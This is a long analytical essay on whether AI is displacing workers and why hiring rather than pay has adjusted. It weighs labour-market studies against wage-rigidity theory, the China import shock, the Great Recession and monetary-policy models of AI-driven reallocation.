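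Education is harder to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from about 18 points to 9 at firms in the data since 2018. At firms in the data since 2021, it falls from 19 to 6 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, so the adjustment might remove the effect of something that happened to graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, the adjustment also removes part of AI's own effect. The gap also appears among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, so disrupted teaching is unlikely to explain all of it.

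The 19 per cent figure may also be too high for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data, but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample contains few very small firms, so some of the jobs may have moved to employers outside it.

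*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' summary, describes these results as patterns rather than estimates of what AI caused. That seems right, because the size of AI's contribution is very uncertain, even though AI is the most natural explanation for a gap that keeps widening and is concentrated in automated work.

### Longer searches for work

Surveys of unemployed people also suggest that hiring has weakened. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving their jobs faster.

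Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found the same thing in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. Their most exposed group consists of occupations where AI could help with at least three-quarters of tasks, such as software development and bookkeeping. Between the end of 2022 and May 2026, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points in this group, 0.6 points in the next group and 0.4 points in the two less exposed groups. The most exposed group makes up only 4 per cent of the labour force.

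Most of the difference came from a lower chance of finding a job. Ahn and Carollo also combined exposure with a measure of AI adoption, based on how often employers in a worker's industry ask for AI skills in job adverts. Among exposed workers, the chance of finding a job fell further in industries that had adopted more AI. This is useful evidence because a high exposure score only shows that AI could do the work.

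Before language models became common, each additional standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with 0.79 percentage points of extra growth in individuals' hourly pay over 12 months. Afterwards, the advantage was about 0.37 points. Among people who stayed with their employer, it shrank from 0.65 points to about 0.15. Exposed workers' pay was still growing slightly faster than other people's, even though they had become harder to re-employ.

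The advantage did not shrink for exposed workers who changed employers. This may be because pay for new jobs is rigid, or because employers who hire fewer people are choosing stronger candidates who can ask for more. Average pay for job changers is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Ahn and Carollo estimate that the natural rate of unemployment has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since language models were introduced, with considerable uncertainty. They calculate the unemployment rate implied by lasting changes in job loss and job finding. A separate calculation, based on how unevenly workers' job prospects are spread, gives 0.1 to 0.15 points. Neither calculation depends on rigid wages, whereas the extra unemployment in Akerlof, Dickens and Perry's 1996 model comes from low inflation and the resulting wage wedge. A planner therefore shouldn't add the 0.2-point figure to an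 estimate from the 1996 model or treat the figure as confirmation of it.

AI also accounts for only part of the general fall in job finding. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond brief, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) attribute roughly half of the fall since mid-2023 to less exposed workers. Ahn and Carollo found some recovery for exposed workers in early 2026, in both vacancies per unemployed person and the chance of finding a job. Firms may have been waiting to see what AI could do before they hired. If so, lower pay would not necessarily have persuaded them to hire sooner.

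### Why some unemployment studies find nothing

Several studies have found no effect of AI on unemployment. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that unemployment had risen faster among the least exposed workers. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, although hiring of young people may have slowed. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in the result, but other studies have found similar results.

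Unemployment by occupation is a poor measure of how first-time jobseekers are doing, because the household survey records an unemployed person's last occupation, and a new graduate may never have had one. People to whom Ahn and Carollo could not directly assign an exposure score account for 0.2 points of the 0.7-point rise in national unemployment since November 2022. The Dallas Fed found that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into a job from outside the workforce, rather than because of layoffs or low job-finding rates among the unemployed.

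*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing all recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group in the summer of 2026. Counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to graduates' unemployment rate but did not change the result.

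This is good evidence against a sudden rise in graduate unemployment, but graduates may still have fewer jobs to choose from. Those who cannot become junior programmers may take less exposed work, perhaps for lower pay, and still count as employed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the jobs that young people lost in exposed ones.

### Steady pay in industries and occupations

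Pay has kept rising in the industries most exposed to AI. In a February 2026 Dallas Fed article, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Scott Davis found that employment in the most exposed tenth of industries had fallen by 1 per cent since late 2022, while total American employment had grown by about 2.5 per cent. Average weekly wages in those industries rose by 8.5 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent nationally. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5 per cent but wages rose by 16.7 per cent.

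Having fewer juniors would raise these averages, but probably not by enough to explain the software figure. Suppose a company has 80 senior engineers on $150,000 and 20 juniors on $80,000. If five juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, employment falls by 5 per cent and average pay rises by about 2 per cent. Pay in computer systems design rose by 9 percentage points more than the national average, so many experienced engineers probably got larger raises. This suggests that AI had not lowered the notional wage for most of them.

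Across 205 occupations, Scott Davis found no overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022, but the relationship varied with how much experience raises pay. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with 0.28 percentage points less annual wage growth in occupations where experience adds nothing to pay, and about 0.2 points more where it adds a lot. A planner who saw only the average might therefore wrongly conclude that no wages were moving, when gains and losses could be canceling out.

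A European Central Bank study, *AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026), reaches a similar result over a longer period. It groups American occupations by the risk that AI will substitute for workers. High-risk jobs grew about 15 percentage points less than low-risk jobs between 2019 and 2025, other things being equal, according to the study as quoted in Allwork.Space's *AI has not yet hurt overall U.S. employment or wages* (2026). The ECB's abstract reports no corresponding gap in wages.

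Invezz's *ECB study flags limited impact of AI boom on US jobs* (2026) explains that the comparison allows for developments in each sector. High-risk jobs still made up 33 per cent of employment at the end of the period, down from 35 per cent. But AI cannot have caused the whole gap, because it is measured from 2019 and so includes the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT. The study is better evidence that employment can shift between occupations without a matching change in pay than of how much of the shift AI caused.

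### Does Apollo's 6.7 mean per cent or percentage points?

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, finds the opposite pattern, with lower pay and no clear change in employment. They used government data on average pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They measure an occupation's exposure by the share of its tasks that people have used Claude for, and call it highly exposed if that share is at least 0.5. Only 11 occupations qualify, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers.

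Their summary describes "a 6.7% decline in real wage growth", but in the main text, wages grew about 6.7 percentage points more slowly. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* reported the figure in percentage points. If real wages had been growing by 3 per cent a year, a 6.7 per cent decline in growth would reduce that to 2.8 per cent, whereas with a 6.7-point decline, real wages would fall by 3.7 per cent.

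The regression measures the logarithm of pay and gives a coefficient of −0.0667. As Edlich and Slok describe it, this means that real pay in the 11 occupations averaged about 6.5 per cent less in 2023–2025 than if it had kept its earlier relationship to pay elsewhere. It is therefore roughly right to express the gap in percentage points of total growth between the two periods, but not of growth per year.

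The size of the effect is doubtful for other reasons. The estimate shrinks to 1.9 per cent when Edlich and Slok lower the cutoff for high exposure to 0.4, and to a statistically insignificant 1.7 per cent when they raise it to 0.6. They say the main result lies between these two, but it is more than three times as large as either. If AI were lowering pay, the highest cutoff should probably show the largest effect.

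In their breakdown by type of work, Edlich and Slok report an estimate for blue-collar jobs, but no blue-collar occupation in their appendix reaches the 0.5 cutoff, so the estimate could not have come from comparing jobs above and below it. They may have used the exposure score itself in these regressions, and perhaps in the main one. In that case, −0.0667 would be the effect of going from a score of zero to a score of one, which no occupation has, and the implied pay gap between the 11 occupations and the rest would be only about 3 per cent. The 24.3 per cent fall they report for service workers is even less reliable, since medical transcription is the only service occupation above the cutoff.

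The appendix also shows that between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell by a simple average of 0.9 per cent in the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4 per cent in the others. That difference of 1.3 points is much smaller than the main estimate of 6.7. The main estimate compares 2023–2025 with the average of 2015–2022, so it counts any divergence that had already happened by 2022 as an effect of AI. Axios adds that data-centre construction may have raised pay for electricians and builders, which would lower exposed workers' relative pay even if AI had not affected what their own employers offered.

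A small fall in relative pay remains plausible, but 6.7 per cent is not a safe planning figure. The study also does not show that employment held steady. It estimates a fall of about 6 per cent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 21 per cent to a rise of about 11 per cent. Young workers are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a 19 per cent fall in their numbers would reduce total employment by less than 2 per cent, which is too small a change for Edlich and Slok to have detected.

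### How the choice of measure changes the answer

| Study | Exposure measure | Employment or hiring | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Tasks a language model could help with | 19% gap at ages 22–25 | Individuals' base pay: small differences |
| Ahn and Carollo | The same, plus AI adoption in the industry | Larger fall in job finding | Individuals' hourly pay growth: smaller advantage |
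| Davis | Overlap between AI's abilities and those a job needs | 1% fall in the most exposed industries | Average occupational pay: no relationship |
| Moder and Pommer | Risk that AI substitutes for workers | Growth 15 points lower in high-risk jobs | No gap |
| Edlich and Slok | Tasks people have used Claude for | No clear effect | Average occupational pay: lower |

These studies often disagree about which jobs are exposed. Ahn and Carollo put software developers, bookkeeping clerks and writers in their most exposed group. In Edlich and Slok's data, these jobs score 0.29, 0.31 and 0.25, so all three are in the comparison group. If AI lowered writers' pay, the measured effect on exposed occupations would be smaller. Translators and interpreters, who score 0.43, are in the comparison group too. Edlich and Slok's pay data also exclude the self-employed, so they would not show any fall in freelance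 translation rates.

Age matters because most workers already have jobs, so if AI has mainly reduced entry-level hiring, an average across all ages will hardly change for years. That makes the large gap in the ADP data compatible with the small effects in studies of whole occupations. It also means a planner could find healthy total employment in an occupation that has almost stopped hiring newcomers.

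The choice of pay measure has a less predictable effect. Losing junior workers distorts an occupation's average pay. Tracking individuals' base pay avoids that problem but leaves out bonuses. Adjusting for inflation doesn't affect comparisons between occupations in the same year, but it hides pay freezes. When prices rise, a worker who stays on $60,000 for two years appears to have had a pay cut, which obscures the binding money wage.

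### What would show that wage rigidity is the cause

The studies agree reasonably well that hiring has adjusted more than pay. Wage rigidity is one explanation, and the unchanged starting pay of young workers is the best evidence for it so far. But employment can fall without pay falling even if employers are free to set any wage.

Even without a wage floor, pay in translation can stay level while employment shrinks, because workers have alternatives. If new graduates can earn the same salary in other work, they will turn down a publisher that offers translators less. This is most plausible for young people who have not yet committed to an occupation. Fan's estimate that few workers switch occupations suggests that it is less plausible for experienced workers, and the longer job searches that Kaymak found imply that their alternatives are limited.

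Pay would also stay level if AI did some junior work for less than any feasible wage, because employers would have no reason to offer people a lower salary to do it. The remaining juniors might do different tasks for the same pay. Ahn and Carollo found that changes of activity within the same job have become more common in the most exposed occupations since 2025.

The size of the gap is a reason to doubt that wage rigidity explains all of it. With a labour-demand elasticity of 1, employers would need to cut young workers' pay by 19 per cent to close a 19 per cent employment gap. With an elasticity of 0.5, the cut would need to be 34 per cent. Demand for young workers may be more elastic because experienced staff can replace them, and at an elasticity of 2 the required cut is 10 per cent. Even that is a large cut in a normal starting salary, and it would close the gap only if AI has left enough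 junior work to do.

Better data could separate these explanations:

- **Freezes by occupation.** Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz used ADP's contracted pay rates to count freezes in earlier years. A new count would show whether job-stayers in exposed occupations have had more freezes since 2022 than other workers.
- **Starting pay for identical jobs.** Actual offers for the same job title at the same workplace would improve on the adverts that Hazell and Taska used.
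- **Total pay.** Bonuses and new grants of shares would show whether employers are cutting the flexible part of pay.
- **What applicants would accept.** If many qualified people would take the job for less than it pays, the wage is too high to balance supply and demand. If few would, workers' alternatives are probably holding it up.

The most informative test would compare firms that readily froze or cut pay before 2022 with firms that almost never cut it. If rigid pay explains the hiring slowdown, junior hiring in exposed occupations, relative to less exposed jobs at the same firms, should have fallen more where pay was most rigid. If it fell equally at both kinds of firm, even though starting pay dropped at the more flexible ones, making pay easier to adjust would probably do little for hiring.

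## Testing the explanation against earlier economic shocks

AI has affected work for only a few years, so nobody can yet observe whether rigid pay turns its effects into lasting job loss. Economists have followed earlier shocks for much longer. The surge in Chinese imports to the United States is the closest match to AI because it cut demand for some workers and left others almost untouched.

### What Chinese imports did to jobs and pay

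In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Only some specialised in goods that China had begun to export, such as furniture. The researchers used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growing capacity from that of changes in American demand.

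Where Chinese imports rose by an additional $1,000 per worker, the unemployed share of the working-age population rose by 0.22 percentage points more over a decade, and the share neither working nor looking for work rose by 0.55 points more. Average pay in manufacturing did not fall measurably, while pay in other work fell by about 0.8 per cent.

A binding wage floor in manufacturing would produce that pattern. But average pay also holds up if the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs first, and Chinese competition lowered earnings most for people who already earned little.

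China's export growth levelled off around 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that areas exposed to Chinese imports had not recovered by 2019. They estimate that the imports lowered the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job by 1.54 percentage points, which is 55 per cent of the total decline. Other work replaced few of the lost factory jobs, and 86 per cent of the loss became a fall in the overall employment rate. Between 2000 and 2019, income per person grew by 1.8 percentage points less in an area at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

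These are all comparisons between places, and adding them up can give a misleading national total. In 2022, using an early version of the model described below, Rodríguez-Clare, Ulate and Vasquez calculated that the regional estimates imply 4.4 million lost jobs by 2007 if areas without exposure lost none. The model gave 0.47 million. They have since changed the model's settings, so the size of the correction is uncertain. The same problem affects the 19 per cent gap among young workers in AI-exposed occupations, because some of those workers found jobs in the comparison occupations.

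### A wage floor in a model of trade

In standard trade models, wages move until everyone who wants a job has one, so imports can't cause unemployment. *Trade with Nominal Rigidities* (Rodríguez-Clare, Ulate and Vásquez, 2020) adds the rule that a manufacturing industry's money wage can't fall below a fixed fraction of the previous year's. In the 2024 revision that fraction is about 0.99, so pay can fall by at most about 1 per cent a year.

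Suppose furniture workers in one state earn $40,000, and Chinese competition lowers the wage at which all of them would find work to $38,900. If pay can fall by at most 1% a year, it falls only to $39,600 in the first year, so employers want fewer workers than there are people looking for jobs. In the second year it falls to $39,204, and some of the unemployed find work. In the third year it could fall as low as $38,812, so it settles at the market wage of $38,900 and the additional unemployment ends. During the adjustment, some people stop looking for work because they might not find a job.

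The full model covers 50 states and 12 manufacturing industries, and simulates a rise in Chinese productivity from 2001 to 2007. By 2007 the shock has added 1.25 percentage points to national unemployment, but by 2016 this increase has almost disappeared. Pay that fell by 1 per cent a year would be about 15 per cent lower after sixteen years, so few industries in the model can have needed a larger cut.

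The wage floor reduces the average gain to Americans from trade with China from 0.31 per cent of income to 0.12 per cent. If the shock continues until 2011, which fits the duration of the damage better, the gain almost disappears.

Higher inflation would have shortened the adjustment. The additional unemployment totaled about six point-years over the decade, where a point-year is one percentage point for one year. Removing the first point-year of unemployment would have taken about 1.6 point-years of additional inflation, and removing all six would have taken too much inflation to be practical.

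| Effect of $1,000 more imports per worker, over a decade | Observed | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed, share of working-age population | +0.22 points | +0.22 (chosen to match) |
| Outside the labour force | +0.55 points | +0.55 (chosen to match) |
| Manufacturing employment | −0.60 points | −0.61 points |
| Other employment | −0.18 points | −0.17 points |
| Manufacturing pay | +0.15%, not clearly different from zero | +0.02% |
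| Other pay | −0.76% | −1.18% |

Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues chose the model's settings to reproduce the first two rows, so those rows are not evidence for the wage floor. The other rows are more informative. The model gets the split between manufacturing and other jobs, which was not used to choose its settings, nearly right, but it predicts too large a fall in pay outside manufacturing.

### How much of this is really wage rigidity?

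The floor of 1 per cent a year is stricter than it sounds. The model holds total world spending in dollars constant for simplicity, and only the difference between the growth of spending and the floor matters. If spending grew by 4 per cent a year, an equally strict floor would force manufacturing employers to raise money wages by about 3 per cent a year.

Employers who froze pay would adjust much faster. With wages elsewhere growing at the current 3.1 per cent, a freeze lowers relative pay by 10 per cent in about three and a half years. If relative pay falls by 1 per cent a year, the same fall takes more than ten years. The model's workers therefore look more like people whose firm gives everyone a standard raise than like people on frozen pay.

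More likely, the floor also stands in for obstacles other than wage rigidity. Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues acknowledge that labour markets have frictions well beyond wage rigidity and call their floor a compact way to capture them. Its value also changes with other assumptions, to 2 per cent a year if pay is rigid in every industry and to 0.3 per cent if other rich countries fix their exchange rates to the dollar. Planners shouldn't treat any of these figures as a measurement of what employers do.

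The national total is also somewhat doubtful. American unemployment was 4.6 per cent in 2007, so subtracting 1.25 points would put it below 3.5 per cent, which is very low. But the housing boom may have hidden some of the effect by creating construction jobs.

Better evidence comes from comparing places where pay was more and less rigid before the shock. Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues divided states by the share of workers whose hourly pay had fallen from one year to the next. In states with few pay cuts, the same rise in imports had increased unemployment by 0.17 percentage points more by 2007, a large difference compared with the average effect of 0.22 points. The difference faded in later years, as expected if wage floors bind only temporarily.

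This resembles the test that would be most useful for AI, but it compares states rather than firms. The pay data come from a household survey, so many of the recorded cuts may be reporting errors. States with rigid pay may also have had more unions or older factories, which could have raised unemployment for other reasons. Even so, this is the most direct sign that wage rigidity made the job losses worse.

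### Canada in the 1990s

Canada came closer than most countries to testing the 1996 model's main prediction, that very low inflation permanently raises unemployment. It adopted inflation targets in 1991, and inflation fell from about 5 per cent to an average of 1.5 per cent in 1992–1996. Unemployment rose from 7.5 per cent in 1989 to over 11 per cent in 1993, and was still about 9 per cent in 1997. Fortin blamed this slump largely on the Bank of Canada's tight monetary policy and argued that wage rigidity made low inflation harmful.

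The wage wedge formula gives a rough estimate that, with 1.5 per cent inflation and 1 per cent productivity growth, between 13 and 27 per cent of firms would have wanted to cut money wages. The lower figure uses the spread of wage changes that Crawford and Wright found in Canadian union contracts, and the higher one uses the standard deviation of 4 points from the earlier worked example. When Canadian union contracts included no raise, they nearly always froze wages instead of cutting them, which fits the theory well.

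However, the effect on unemployment was probably modest. In the same calculation, lowering inflation from 5 to 1.5 per cent raises unemployment by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points, even if no firm cuts pay. Canadian unemployment averaged about 10 per cent in 1991–1997, more than 2.5 points above its 1989 level. The estimate would be higher if wages stayed too high from one year to the next, and comparing with 1989, a boom year, exaggerates the rise in unemployment.

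High interest rates are the main rival explanation. They reduced spending regardless of what happened to wages, and government cuts in the middle of the decade reduced it further. The recovery supports this view. By 2000 unemployment had fallen to 6.8 per cent, and inflation was still below 3 per cent. If low inflation had permanently raised the natural rate by several points, unemployment could not have fallen that far without inflation rising sharply. A permanent increase of half a point would be much harder to rule out.

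### Pay freezes after the Great Recession

The recession that began in the United States in late 2007 required a larger adjustment. Unemployment rose by about five points, to 10 per cent in October 2009. The conventional estimate is that each point of unemployment lowers wage growth by half a point, so average notional wage growth should have dropped by about 2.5 points. If it had been 3 per cent before the recession, it would have fallen to 0.5 per cent, and about 45 per cent of firms would have wanted to cut pay, again assuming a standard deviation of 4 points.

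Many employers froze pay after the Great Recession instead of cutting it, and *Downward Nominal Wage Rigidities Bend the Phillips Curve* (Daly and Hobijn, 2014) reports that the share of American workers with frozen pay reached a record. Bruce Fallick and colleagues, cited by Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues, found no evidence that severe distress in the labour market made pay less rigid. At least over a few years, this counts against Hogan's suggestion that rigidity would fade once employers needed pay cuts badly enough.

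In the recovery, wage growth kept slowing as unemployment fell, although it normally picks up. Daly and Hobijn explain this with a build-up of pay cuts that employers had wanted to make but hadn't. If the market wage falls 6 per cent below what a firm pays and the firm freezes pay, its workers gradually become affordable again as prices and other wages rise. The firm can start hiring before it has any reason to give raises, so unemployment and wage growth fall together.

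The Phillips curve, which plots wage growth against unemployment, therefore bends. In the recession, unemployment rises a lot while wage growth falls little, and in the recovery, wage growth stays low for longer than one would expect from the unemployment rate. The bend is sharper when inflation is low, because wage freezes then take longer to lower real pay. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe's model with different degrees of wage rigidity gives a similar curve.

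Hidden unemployment could also explain weak raises. As the official unemployment rate fell, many people who had stopped looking for work or could find only part-time jobs were still competing for vacancies. That would hold down pay growth even without a wage floor, but it does not obviously explain why so many workers' pay did not change at all. Both explanations could be true, and the pay freezes are good evidence that wage rigidity shaped the recovery.

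They are much weaker evidence that rigidity caused the job losses. A financial crisis had cut spending across the economy, and lower wages would have made it harder for indebted households to keep spending. Autor and colleagues also found that the areas the recession hit hardest still had lower employment rates ten years after it ended. A pay freeze would normally have closed a moderate wage gap long before then.

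### Countries that could not devalue

A country with its own currency can lower all its wages at once, relative to other countries', by letting the currency fall. If it has fixed its exchange rate or joined a currency union, money wages themselves have to fall. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe modelled this situation in a 2016 paper, from which Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues took their wage floor. In their model, wages rise in a boom and cannot fall fast enough to keep everyone in work when the boom ends.

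The floor in that model lets wages fall by about 1.6 per cent a year, on the same basis as the 1 per cent in the trade model. If a country's wages are 20 per cent too high, devaluation can correct them within days, while cutting them at that rate would take about 11 years.

An occupation is like a country that cannot devalue its currency. Translators and accountants are both paid in dollars, so when machine drafts make translation less valuable, there is no exchange rate that can fall to lower translators' pay relative to accountants'.

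The best evidence that the exchange rate matters comes from a study by Fadinger, Herkenhoff and Schymik, which Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues summarise. When German exporters became more competitive, other euro area countries lost manufacturing jobs, while their money wages hardly responded. European countries with flexible exchange rates had no significant job losses from the same competition. Countries outside the euro also differ in other ways, including how their central banks respond to a downturn, so the exchange rate may not explain the whole difference.

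Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues also describe a study by Costinot, Sarvimäki and Vogel of Finland after its trade agreement with the Soviet Union collapsed. Employment fell more in the short run than in the long run, whereas pay changed more in the long run. We would expect this pattern if wages adjust slowly, and the three economists argue that it does not fit a model in which the only obstacle is the time people need to find jobs.

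Wages fell in some euro countries. In Ireland, half of workers who stayed in their jobs took a pay cut in 2009–2010, although unemployment still rose steeply. Irish workers could all see that the whole economy was in trouble, and Bewley found that staff will accept a cut that saves many jobs. A profitable publisher that needs fewer translators will find it much harder to convince staff that a pay cut is needed to save jobs.

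### Why the damage outlasted the wage floor

In exposed American areas, most of the lasting employment loss from Chinese imports came from people leaving the labour force. Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues extended the original comparison to 2020, when the effect on unemployment was about a tenth of its 2007 size, while the effect on the share of people outside the labour force was still about half its 2007 size. Unemployment therefore accounted for 29 per cent of the employment shortfall in 2007 and only about 7 per cent in 2020.

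Wage rigidity can directly explain the part of the employment loss that faded. It may also have contributed to the part that remained, because people who could not find a job in 2005 might have given up and never returned. But the Akerlof, Dickens and Perry model leaves out the main reasons people might not return, including loss of skills and the decline of whole local industries. Planners will therefore probably find that some people are still out of work when the wage floor stops binding.

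Autor and colleagues found that job losses from imports led only immigrants and US-born people aged 25 to 39 to move away, whereas economists used to assume that people in general would leave places where jobs had disappeared. In areas with few graduates, the working-age population did not shrink at all in response to imports. Exposure to imports even made people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 less likely to take a job in another area.

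The government payments that rose most in exposed areas were Social Security and Medicare, which mainly go to people who have retired or whom the government considers too disabled to work. Means-tested help for poor households hardly changed. Social Security and Medicare made it possible to live without a job but did little to help people into a new one.

Experience in a furniture factory is worth less to a hospital or a shop than to another furniture factory. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers through administrative records until 2019. By then, the employment gap between manufacturing workers exposed to import competition and similar workers elsewhere had mostly closed. But the exposed workers were more likely to have moved into industries that pay similar workers less, and those who had started on low or middling pay were less likely to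 have reached the top third of earners. Flexible wages would not have restored the value of their experience.

**Local decline.** In 2000, 43 per cent of working-age people in North Hickory, a furniture-making area in North Carolina, worked in manufacturing. When factories in a place like this close, their suppliers lose orders and local shops lose customers. In areas with few graduates, imports lowered total employment by about 40 per cent more than they lowered manufacturing employment, so other businesses must have cut jobs too. Coal-mining areas followed a similar course, with employment rates still low more than 25 years after the industry began to shrink in 1980.

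A local economy can regain its lost jobs without the displaced workers recovering. The 2025 study found that jobs in health care, schools, shops and restaurants grew quickly in exposed areas after 2010, and by 2019 had more than replaced the lost factory jobs. Young people entering work and immigrants took most of the new jobs. The share of the population in work was still about one percentage point lower for each standard deviation of exposure, because the population had also grown. The 2021 study, which used different data and controls, found no such growth in non-factory jobs, but both found that the employment rate stayed low.

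Manufacturing also shrank mainly because fewer young men without degrees entered it, and less because existing workers left. Adjustment through reduced hiring is therefore not unique to AI.

### How AI differs from Chinese imports

China's share of world manufacturing exports took 24 years to rise from 3 per cent to almost 18 per cent. Over 19 years, one standard deviation of exposure to Chinese imports removed about one in seven local manufacturing jobs. Young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations fell 19 per cent behind in less than four years. These figures cover different groups, and AI may not have caused all of that gap, but retirements and normal turnover have far less time to absorb a shock that moves this quickly. If AI keeps spreading at this pace, more of the adjustment will fall on people who already have jobs.

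Import competition hit factory towns in the South and Midwest, while AI becomes available to every office with an internet connection at about the same time. The gaps among young workers are large in professional, information and financial services, which tend to cluster in big, varied cities. Imports did little harm to total employment in areas with a wide mix of industries, although Autor and colleagues consider this result tentative. Local decline may therefore matter less with AI. Moving will also help workers less, since a translator who changes cities will still face machine translation.

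Most jobs with high AI exposure are graduate jobs, while the workers who suffered most from imports had no degree. Areas with many graduates, such as Raleigh in North Carolina, also lost factory jobs, but by 2016 exposure to imports had raised their overall employment rate, partly because people left. By 2019 each additional percentage point of import penetration had reduced the working-age population of these areas by about 9 per cent.

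Graduates are willing to move and retrain, which is a reason to expect a faster recovery this time. But the graduates who left Raleigh could find work in expanding industries that needed their skills, and AI may be reducing demand in those industries as well. This is a serious concern because Fan found that AI affects occupations with similar skills at the same time.

Call centres are closer to the factory case. Few of their jobs require a degree, and one large centre can be a small town's main employer. If AI takes over most of the centre's calls, planners should use North Hickory as a guide to how long recovery might take, and expect it to continue well after pay has adjusted.

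## Allowing for inflation and interest rates

A transition plan needs an assumption about inflation because frozen pay falls relative to other wages only as fast as those wages rise, and wages usually grow faster when prices do. It also needs one about interest rates, because when a central bank raises them to bring inflation down, firms across the economy hire fewer people, including firms that might have taken on a displaced translator.

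The central bank sets one interest rate for the whole economy, so if it cut the rate in response to unemployment caused by AI, it would encourage people to spend more on everything. Some of the extra money would reach publishers, but some would reach builders who already can't find enough electricians, and they would raise their prices. An occupation of 100,000 people makes up less than one in a thousand American workers, so nearly all the extra spending would go elsewhere.

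### One shrinking sector and one growing sector

Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary Policy in Times of Structural Reallocation*, worked out what a central bank should do when demand moves permanently from one part of the economy to another. They had the pandemic in mind. Their model has two sectors, which both start with full employment and stable prices. Money wages can rise but not fall, changing prices is costly for firms, and the central bank controls total spending.

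If total spending is low, both sectors have unemployment and there is no inflation. If it is high, both have full employment and rising prices. In between, only the shrinking sector has unemployment and only the growing sector has rising prices. The best policy always keeps spending in this middle range, so the central bank should accept some inflation above its target even though unemployment is also high.

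In their first example, each sector starts with half the workers and half the spending, and then tastes shift so that 52 per cent of spending goes to the growing sector. If total spending stays the same, the shrinking sector sells 4 per cent less and 4 per cent of its workers lose their jobs. The growing sector has no spare workers, so its prices rise by 4 per cent. The country as a whole then has 2 per cent unemployment and about 2 per cent inflation.

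To get everyone back to work, the central bank has to raise total spending by about 4 per cent. Prices in the growing sector then rise by about 8 per cent in total, and consumer prices by about 4 per cent. The growing sector's goods need to become 8 per cent more expensive relative to the shrinking sector's, and since wages in the shrinking sector can't fall, the whole change has to come from higher prices in the growing sector. Tobin made essentially the same argument in 1972.

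### What happens when the shock is AI

Three economists at the Bank of Canada, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, replaced the change in tastes with a change in technology. One sector, with 30 per cent of spending and workers, adopts AI, and the rest of the economy does not. The wage floor is simple:

W(t) ≥ W(t − 1)

The money wage in each sector can't be lower than in the previous period. If AI-adopting firms want only 96 of their sector's 100 workers at that wage, the other four are unemployed.

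Brault and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI. "Augmentation" makes people more productive at the tasks they already do, as when a translator looks up terms faster. In the simulation, it raises workers' productivity by 3 per cent. "Automation" moves tasks from people to machines. In the simulation, it raises the share of tasks that machines can do from 30 to 34 per cent. Brault and colleagues chose these sizes so that either kind would raise the sector's output by about 2 per cent if everyone stayed in work.

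Augmentation causes unemployment only because firms are slow to change their prices. Their costs fall by about 2 per cent, but they pass on only part of the saving, so sales don't grow enough to keep all their workers busy now that each produces more.

Automation directly reduces the need for workers. In the model it also raises firms' costs, because every firm wants more machines at the same time and the supply is fixed, which makes machines more expensive to use. Firms then raise their prices and sell less. If prices were flexible, they would rise more and sales would fall further, because firms would pass on the whole cost increase.

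The table compares the two. The rate cuts and the figures in the last row are Brault and colleagues' results. The other figures come from solving their equations with the same settings.

| | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in the AI sector, interest rate unchanged | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| National unemployment, interest rate unchanged | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Change in consumer prices, interest rate unchanged | −0.2% | +0.2% |
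| Rate cut needed for full employment | 1.48 points | 3.34 points |
| Prices in the AI sector after the cut | −0.6% | +1.2% |
| Prices in the rest of the economy after the cut | +1.4% | +3.3% |
| Consumer prices after the cut | +0.8% | +2.7% |
| Extra inflation for each point of unemployment removed | 1.98 points | 1.95 points |

Reducing unemployment by one percentage point takes almost the same amount of extra inflation in both cases. Automation is the harder problem because it creates more unemployment and raises prices even before the central bank acts.

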